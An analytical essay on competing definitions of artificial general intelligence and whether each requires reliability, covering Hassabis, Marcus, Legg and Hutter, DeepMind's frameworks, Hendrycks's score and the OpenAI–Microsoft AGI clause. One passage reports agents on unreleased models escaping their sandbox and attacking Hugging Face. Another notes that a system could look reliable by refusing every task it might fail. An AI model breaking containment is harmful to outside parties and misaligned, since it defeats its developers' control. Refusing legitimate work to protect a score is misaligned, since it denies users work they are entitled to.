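Hassabis is probably the best-known advocate of consistency as a requirement for AGI. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI means a system with all human cognitive capabilities (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025). He said current models lacked long-term memory and hierarchical planning, among other things, and were strong in some areas but surprisingly weak in others. He wanted "consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks".

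At Google's 2025 developer conference, Demis Hassabis proposed testing for AGI by how long it takes to find an obvious flaw in a system. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI, whereas an individual could find one in that year's chatbots within minutes, such as a school maths problem they couldn't solve or a simple game they couldn't play.

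In the same interview he set a very wide range of tasks for AGI, saying it should match the best that human brains have done, including those of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He distinguished this from "typical human intelligence", which he described as what 90% of people can do, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Kantrowitz's edited version has "can't do", which makes less sense as a description of a typical person.

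He has since repeated the complaint with new examples. Later in 2025, Firstpost reported him saying that the average person shouldn't be able to find a trivial flaw so easily, a gentler standard than requiring months of work by experts to find one. By then Gemini had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made simple mistakes in school maths. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named consistency, continual learning and long-term planning as the main gaps. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness".

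His forecasts have changed more than his criterion. In January 2025 he estimated that AGI was three to five years away, and that May he estimated five to ten. By May 2026 he broadly expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

The flaw-finding test is useful because it implies a rough error rate. Suppose five experts each try 50 tasks a day for 40 working days, for a total of 10,000 tasks. If they choose tasks at random and find one failure, the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, or four nines of reliability. Real experts would look for weak points, so the system would have to be more reliable than that. But Hassabis asks only about obvious flaws, so obscure ones wouldn't count.

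But the test cannot distinguish unreliability from lack of breadth, because agents A and B would both fail it after about ten randomly chosen questions. Most of Hassabis's examples look like lack of breadth, which is B's problem. If a chatbot cannot play a game, it lacks an ability, and running it again wouldn't help. One exception is his remark in New Delhi that models can get elementary maths wrong "if you pose the question in a certain way". This concerns reliability in the strict sense, because a dependable system shouldn't be sensitive to wording.

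When Hassabis asks for consistency "across the board", he mostly means that a system should be about equally good at every task, which is a demand for breadth. He and Brockman, who expects AGI to be jagged, disagree largely about how good a system's weakest abilities must be. Hassabis sets that level much higher, measuring it against the best people in history.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) contains a reply to him. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. If so, easily found flaws mainly show that the system is unlike us. An octopus could presumably find obvious holes in human abilities within minutes. This is a good answer to anyone who treats strangeness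 as proof of stupidity, but it is less helpful to a user, who has to predict where the system will fail and can normally do so only by analogy with people.

### Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In February 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment by Chen and colleagues. They argue their case at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They name flexibility, generality and reliability as the core properties of general intelligence and say real-world evidence shows that all three remain elusive.

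People who define AGI by reliability begin by arguing that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that some researchers and companies later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces Capraro's summary that the original definition rested on "robustness, generalization, and reliability".

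Early definitions support generalization better than reliability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, theirs requires breadth but doesn't specify a success rate. Even a clear original meaning wouldn't settle which definition is more useful now.

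They also argue that benchmarks are poor evidence, both because of the problem of training on the test, which Marcus and Davis had raised in 2023, and because a benchmark isolates a narrow skill from its usual surroundings. In their most telling example, from medicine, Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that models stayed accurate when the researchers withheld key inputs, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A doctor who gives the right diagnosis without looking at the scan has probably picked up a cue in the question, and that cue may be missing from the next patient's file. Here a high score hides a lack of reliability that repeating the same test wouldn't reveal.

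Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also say that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. But the task studies cover much older models, and low returns could reflect slow adoption, since firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Karpathy, who is sceptical of short timelines, told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and couldn't find them either.

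Finally, they deny that behaviour alone can establish intelligence. Pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly about people. Salvaggio notes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that the claim that it can depends on functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing.

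Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input. The researchers call this substitution of plausible text for judgment "epistemia".

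The news study is the best evidence offered about reliability because it examines whether a system's confidence indicates its accuracy. If a model sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers, a user has to check all of them. The study would be stronger evidence if it had also shown that the overconfident ratings were wrong more often, since its only reported measure of success is agreement with people.

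The essay's argument about behaviour is also a problem for a reliability criterion. If producing the right output doesn't show intelligence, neither does producing it reliably. So reliability can only be a necessary condition, and the essay needs a further one about inner processes. It also gives no success rate or test that would change its conclusion, so a developer who accepted the whole essay still wouldn't know what to build.

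### What reliability leaves out

Reliability is not sufficient for AGI. A pocket calculator does arithmetic more reliably than any mathematician, but few people would call it intelligent. A reliability criterion can even reward narrowness, because a system can raise its success rate by refusing every task it might fail, which could make it extremely reliable but useless.

Advocates of reliability also expect AGI to handle a wide range of tasks, and none of them would apply the term to a calculator. They disagree with defenders of breadth about how reliably a system must perform a task before that task counts. Any count of tasks needs a success threshold, and the reliability criterion amounts to a proposal to set it high, so the two positions seem less opposed than their slogans suggest.

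Setting the reliability threshold is the harder problem, because the success rate people need varies widely with the use. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically may be happy with a model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts. A hospital that lets a model set drug doses without supervision would find 99% reliability unacceptable, since that means ten wrong doses per thousand. If the use determines the threshold, the same model would count as AGI for the mathematician but not for the hospital.

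A criterion for AGI that varies from one customer to the next would fit a theory of ability that the philosopher David Lewis introduced and Angelika Kratzer refined. On this theory, whether it is true to say that someone "can" do something depends on the context. It is true that Jane can ride a bicycle if the conversation is about her skills, but not if it is about getting home after a thief has taken her bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that Jane's abilities surely don't change with the interests of whoever is talking about her. Anyone who wants AGI to be a fact about a machine will have the same worry about a criterion that varies by customer.

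The most promising reply is to base the required success rate for each task on human performance. A system would then need to be about as dependable as a competent person doing the same work, so it could miss as many fastballs as a good batter but would have to get drug doses right as often as a good pharmacist. This avoids a single arbitrary percentage and explains why occasional mistakes don't disqualify people. Both sides would then need to know how often competent people make mistakes.

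## Definitions that require both

Several published definitions of AGI specify both a range of tasks or abilities and how well a system must perform across that range, with most using human performance as the standard. These performance requirements rarely cover reliability. A useful test case for each definition is a system that can do everything in the required range but fails at random in one run out of five.

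### Expected reward in every environment

The most general of these definitions is the formula in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which Marcus and his co-authors cite when they argue for reliability. The formula makes precise Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, which they drew from a survey of some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011):

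Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Chance can affect the outcome, so V is an average over many runs, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains.
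- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Giving simple environments more weight also favours agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simpler explanations.

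The sum covers the range of environments, and V measures how well the agent does in each. Because the formula adds the terms, success in some environments can make up for failure in others. Suppose each environment is a single task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agent A from the first section then gets the same score as agent B if the tasks B can do carry 90% of the weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one member of a family in which the weights can be any non-negative numbers. Other weights might raise or lower B's score, but a reader still couldn't tell from the total whether an agent had lost reward through random errors or through gaps in its abilities.

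Reliability can still matter within a single environment. Some environments give a reward only if the agent gets ten things right in a row, and an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time will earn that reward in only 35% of runs. But the sum also includes environments that let the agent retry until it succeeds. The balance between the two kinds depends on how long their programs are, regardless of what a user needs.

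*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two other problems. The scores depend on the choice of reference machine, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. They also depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that, so the "wide range" is much narrower than it looks. There is also no general method for computing K, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* concludes that the formula is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula ranks agents but doesn't include a score at which one becomes an AGI.

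Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided measuring intelligence against humans. An IQ score compares a person with a population, and they thought relative scoring would work badly for machines because some might be many orders of magnitude better than others and all would keep changing.

### Percentiles of human skill

Legg later co-wrote two frameworks at Google DeepMind that do compare machines with people. The earlier one, *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues published in 2023, is a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and "general" means able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance:

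| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human |

"Levels of AGI" (2023) rated ChatGPT at level 1 as a general system and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5 as a narrow one. A general system has to reach a level on most tasks to be rated at it, so it can still be weak at some. Morris and her colleagues thought that level 2 for general systems came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

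The same percentile of human skill can correspond to very different success rates on different tasks. Suppose the typical skilled adult solves 40% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. A system that solves 45% is above the 50th percentile, yet it fails more often than it succeeds. Now suppose the typical pharmacist fills 99.9% of prescriptions correctly. A system that gets 99% right would be near the bottom of the profession. One merit of percentiles is that they require more reliability on tasks that people do reliably.

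A percentile based on average scores can hide unreliability. Suppose a system's translations score 9 out of 10 four times in five, but are unusable and score 0 the fifth time. Its average of 7.2 ranks it above a translator who scores 7 every time, though many clients would rather hire the translator. The percentile would reflect reliability only if the evaluator scored both on their worst work or on how often their work was usable.

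*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid with a profile of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give the system and a large sample of adults the same private tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

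In this scheme, a system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, however well it does on the other nine, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the human sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI.

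They acknowledge that AI systems are erratic, writing that repeating a task can produce "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps. But they list this as a source of uncertainty in the measurement, alongside badly written prompts and contaminated test data. Human testing usually treats inconsistency the same way. If someone's IQ score jumped by 30 points overnight, a psychologist would suspect the test. Legg and Hutter, reviewing intelligence tests, also say that a good test should return about the same score each time the same person takes it.

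Variation in an AI system's results may come from the system itself. An evaluator who runs a task a thousand times can estimate an 80% success rate to within two or three percentage points, but the next user still has a one-in-five chance of failure. Reporting the spread of outcomes separately would make this variation visible, and evaluators who follow the protocol would already be collecting the data.

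The closest match to reliability among the ten faculties is the part of metacognition that includes accurately estimating how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors. This overlaps with what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. Metacognition is also one of the areas where Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks. They treat a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, separately, and say that these affect its safety and reliability. They also say that anyone deploying a system must test it on the actual work, so by their own account a good cognitive profile isn't enough to show that a system is dependable in a particular job.

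### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The definition therefore requires both breadth (versatility) and quality (proficiency). To measure them, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test scores. Their version has ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

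| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

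Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the same is true of AI.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57% describes a 2025 model and is a poor guide to Astra or its competitors. The paper predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because of barriers such as hallucination and the inability to keep learning.

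Avoiding hallucinations is worth four of the 100 points, and both models scored zero on it. It is one of two components of long-term memory retrieval. The other is fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, which is worth six points. One more point, for understanding long documents, depends partly on a hallucination rate below 1%. A model that constantly made things up could therefore score 95% in principle. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, although he puts a lot of weight on reliability elsewhere.

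His two positions are compatible, though, because the definition of AGI requires a score of 100%, which a system can't reach while it is missing those four points. Strength in one domain can hide weakness in another only when the total is used to measure progress below 100%.

Many of the points depend on pass marks, which are success rates. For instance, a system needs more than 85% on a test of physical common sense and at least 90% on two planning benchmarks. It gets full marks in arithmetic if it scores more than 95% on school arithmetic problems. Some pass marks are set at human accuracy, which is 86% on a test of logic, and 87.5% and 85.4% on two tests of working out what other people believe. Of all the definitions here, this one comes closest to requiring that a system be right as often as a person.

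These marks are averages over many different questions, so they can't be used to distinguish agent A from agent B. Accuracy above the threshold also earns no extra points. A model that gets 96% of the arithmetic problems right earns the same two points as one that gets 99.9%, although the first makes 40 times as many mistakes. A system would therefore pass before most of Karpathy's march of nines.

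Hendrycks and colleagues make many of the pass marks subject to "memorization and robustness checks" and advise evaluators to try rephrased questions. They also list, under memory, the ability to apply a user's preferences consistently over time without reminders. But the robustness checks have no numerical standard, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model.

Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the reliability criterion on the use of tools. A developer can reduce hallucinations by letting a model search for facts, but they call this a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness in the model's own memory. An employer who wants correct answers has little reason to care where the answers come from. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better argument that looking up documents doesn't replace the ability to learn from experience, so a system that depends on lookup may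 be unreliable in work that builds up over weeks.

### Averages that penalise gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a simple total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it can't store long-term memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes how the scores are averaged. He argues that mental abilities depend on each other, as the parts of a machine do, and that excellence in one shouldn't make up for the absence of another.

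His tool is the generalised mean. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ and an exponent p, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

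GPT-5's domain scores, as fractions of the maximum, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

- With p = 1, the scores add up to 5.7, and the mean is 0.57.
- With p = 0.5, their square roots add up to about 7.005. Dividing by ten and squaring gives about 0.49.
- With p = 0, the product is zero because the score for memory storage is zero, so the geometric mean is 0.

A single zero would wipe out nine other scores, and Fourati prevents this by raising any zero to one millionth. The geometric mean is then about 0.15. The harmonic mean still rounds to zero. For a single summary figure he averages M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (His GPT-5 scores total 58% instead of 57%. With the scores above, the summary comes to about 23%.)

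GPT-5's summary score depends heavily on the floor of one millionth that Fourati introduced to keep the calculation stable. If the floor were 1% instead, the model's geometric mean would be 0.39 and its summary score would be about 36%, more than ten points higher. Nobody has measured the model's long-term memory precisely enough to say whether its true level is closer to one in a million or one in a hundred.

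The measure is better at showing which improvement would matter most. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 0.3 on memory storage. The ordinary mean rises from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean, with his floor, rises from 15% to 54%. If abilities limit each other in this way, a developer should work on memory before anything else.

As evidence that his summary is realistic, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak support because the percentages are on unrelated scales, and an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average instead.

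What he calls coherence is evenness across domains, and it can point in the opposite direction from reliability. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time in every domain, while agent B is perfect in nine domains and always fails in the tenth:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean with Fourati's floor | 90% | 25% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

A's ten scores are equal, so their generalised mean is that same score whatever the exponent, and A loses nothing for being erratic. B loses most of its score for a gap that users could learn to work around. The coherence measure is therefore a stricter test of breadth. It doesn't change which systems qualify as AGI, since a system with 100% in every domain gets 100% under every mean, and no other system does.

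### Generality as average success

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to stop measuring intelligence altogether. They think evaluators usually assume that there is a real trait called intelligence and that some fixed set of tasks reveals it. Neither assumption is necessary, in their view, if the aim is to find out how widely useful a model is. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

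E(M) = the average of f(t), with tasks t drawn from a distribution Q

f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. The formula has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's, but Q replaces the weights based on complexity. This makes the formula usable, because an evaluator can choose Q to match the work people want done. But the result then depends on that choice, so two evaluators with different customers will disagree about which model is more general.

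Dhar and colleagues note that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They therefore recommend plotting success against difficulty and propose a second measure of generality, the reciprocal of how widely a system's successes spread along the difficulty scale. If a system succeeds on easy tasks and its success drops off cleanly as difficulty rises, the spread is small, and they regard the system as predictable and general.

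The idea is attractive because a user could guess where such a system will fail. But under the formula for the spread, if a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, doubling that difficulty nearly triples the spread, so the more capable system gets the lower generality score. The score can only make sense alongside the average, and even reading the two together doesn't correct this flaw.

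They say they want to know how "generally and dependably" a model performs, but by "dependably" they mean that its performance holds up as the tasks change. They also argue that testing n independent tasks instead of one shrinks the error in the evaluator's estimate by a factor of about √n. Testing a hundred tasks would make the estimate about ten times as precise, but it wouldn't make the model more reliable.

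### One failure in five

If each environment is a single task, the system that can do everything but fails at random in one run out of five scores 80% as high under Legg and Hutter's formula as a perfectly reliable version would. The formula has no threshold, so the lower score doesn't disqualify the system. Dhar and colleagues' average also falls to 80% of the reliable version's. Their second measure improves by about 12%, because fewer successes at every difficulty count as a smaller spread.

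Both DeepMind frameworks rate a system by comparing it with people. A system that was right 80% of the time at everything would therefore rank near the bottom in work that nearly everyone does correctly and near the top in work that most people get wrong. Testing its metacognition might not expose its unreliability. If it reported 80% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which fifth of the answers to check.

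Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the most likely to exclude a system with 80% accuracy. That accuracy misses every pass mark quoted above, so the system would score well below 100%. Exclusion is not certain, because anyone may assess a system by hand under the paper's rules, and a grader who tried a question only once would have an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer. A system that failed one run in 25 would clear all the pass marks. Fourati's average would not change the verdict, since he starts from the same domain scores.

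Even the pass marks can't distinguish this erratic system from one that always fails the same fifth of the questions. Pass^10, the share of questions a system answers correctly on all ten attempts, would be about 11% for the erratic system and 80% for the other.

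## The case against a single AGI threshold

Every definition so far needs a threshold to determine whether a system counts as AGI, and people who accept the same definition could still choose different thresholds. Some critics think choosing one is wasted effort because nothing important happens when a system crosses it.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out this view in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, after OpenAI released its o3 model and several commentators called it a kind of AGI. Kapoor also worked with Rabanser on the four-part account of reliability, so he does care whether AI systems work. He and Narayanan deny only that AI's effects on the world change abruptly when it reaches some level of ability.

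Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and its use had immediate effects. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects to be as immediate.

They argue that a technology's capabilities affect the economy only after firms have built products around them, trained their staff and reorganised their work. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. When a company announces AGI, its customers will still have to make these changes.

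When they discuss danger, they separate capability from power. A system's power is what it can change in its surroundings, which depends on the access people give it. They point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI", which covers both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials or directing experiments. A developer could withhold the access needed to order materials or direct experiments, however good the system becomes at proving theorems.

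They also think nobody can test for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because meeting that definition depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI model that isn't allowed to run large experiments on patients can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. People could therefore date AGI only in retrospect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to agreeing when he launched Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting people to look back in a couple of years and place the creation of AGI at "about this time". According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he also left people free to date the new era from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. The exact crossing therefore can't matter much, even to the company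 announcing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan observe that o3 was useful mainly where errors matter little, and that nobody had yet released a good travel-booking agent. They suspect that people disagree about how close a model is to AGI because they have different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between general ability and dependable use varies with the kind of work. If they are right, AI will become dependable in programming and in tax advice at different times, and any single date for AGI would be an average of those times.

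The argument from slow adoption is weakest for the AI industry itself. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, doubts in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years, since AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that AI systems able to improve themselves could cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of that ability. But they argue that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could qualify as AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself while being far from AGI.

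An incident in the summer of 2026 also weakens their separation of capability from power. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that hundreds of agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Nobody had decided to give the agents that access, so a capable enough system can gain power that its developer meant to withhold. But the incident also supports their main claim, because it happened before Brockman spoke of an AGI era, and a safety team that had waited for that declaration would have acted too late.

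### Toner's fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She accepts that abrupt changes are possible but argues that "AGI" is a poor name for any of them.

Toner argues that while AI was far from human ability, the various definitions of AGI all pointed in roughly the same direction, and the differences between them didn't matter. People could also assume that ability would rise evenly, say from a preschooler's level to a graduate's, so that a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Progress has instead been jagged, and today's systems satisfy some definitions but fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She calls the concept a fuzzy cloud, useful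 as a landmark from a distance but not to someone inside it. In her view, the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but clearly not at human level in most ways.

She proposes that people name the change they expect and what would trigger it. Her candidates include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This would end many arguments in which people are talking about different things, but it wouldn't settle the question of reliability. If AI agents run a laboratory's experiments and a person steps in once a week to fix a problem, someone still has to decide whether that is "fully automated".

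Cotra's milestone handles the problem of choosing a required success rate better than most. It is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The milestone needs no stated success rate because the systems only have to be reliable enough to survive. They can fail any number of times, provided they can repair the damage before they lose power. Even so, Cotra expects a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

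### Putting the definitions through one procedure

Toner's claim that the definitions now come apart is open to a more systematic check, and J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico, has tried one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI, for grading definitions of AGI by whether they could settle a public dispute. Each definition gets a low, partial or high grade on five questions:

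- Does it supply a test that independent evaluators could apply?
- Does it require breadth, over a range that the claimant can't adjust afterwards?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- Does its meaning stay the same over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the grades into one score.

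He then tries out the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The evidence comes from sources from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
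| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undetermined |
| Place on a grid (*Levels of AGI*) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no, only "emerging" |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Skill acquisition (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

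The charter's definition could not be used to judge whether AGI had been reached, because nobody had evidence that AI could replace workers on that scale. A sixth position holds that no shared definition is possible or even desirable, which rules out such a judgment on principle.

Aguilera Briones attributes much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". A performance definition lets a claimant pick the tasks on which the system beats that adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult but require a match in every domain, including long-term memory. Someone who cites wins on selected tasks and then speaks of matching an educated adult is applying the more impressive label to a result on the easier test. Aguilera Briones concludes only that nobody can judge whether the claim is true until its defenders specify the tasks, the comparison and who certifies the result.

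The framework has serious limits, most of which he states himself. He alone chose the definitions, graded them and wrote the claim, and no independent evaluator has repeated the grading. He also wrote the performance definition as a composite of common formulations, so its low grades for vagueness reflect his wording, and a published case such as Chen and colleagues' might do better. The conflict remained when he regrouped the definitions to test it, but he concedes that the test isn't independent because he designed it.

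The verdicts are also dated. The verdict against AGI under the skill-acquisition criterion is based on a best score of 24% in a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since scored 62.7% on that benchmark's successor under the standard harness.

None of the five questions covers how often a system may fail. The closest any comes is a remark that the charter leaves quality, supervision, cost and time open. If two graders each put the same question once to a system that is right 80% of the time at random, they will get different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Their totals over a long test would be close, so the high grade for testability is fair for average performance. But a definition could earn high grades throughout without specifying whether a system must succeed every time or only usually.

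The exercise supports Toner's factual claim, since the same systems count as AGI under some definitions but not others. It gives weaker support for abandoning thresholds. Aguilera Briones wants institutions to commit openly to a definition and be accountable for it, because some consequences depend on a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI.

### A contract that needed a verdict

The best-known example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once AGI arrived. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

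For years OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete one, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures neither breadth nor reliability. Profit is some evidence of reliability, because customers will pay less for a product that keeps failing, but a narrow product could also pass the test if it sold well enough.

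In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI, but it would keep access to models and products through 2032 regardless. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify a test.

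The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. In September, Brockman confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). The companies did not explain the change, and Aguilera Briones rightly warns against guessing at their motives.

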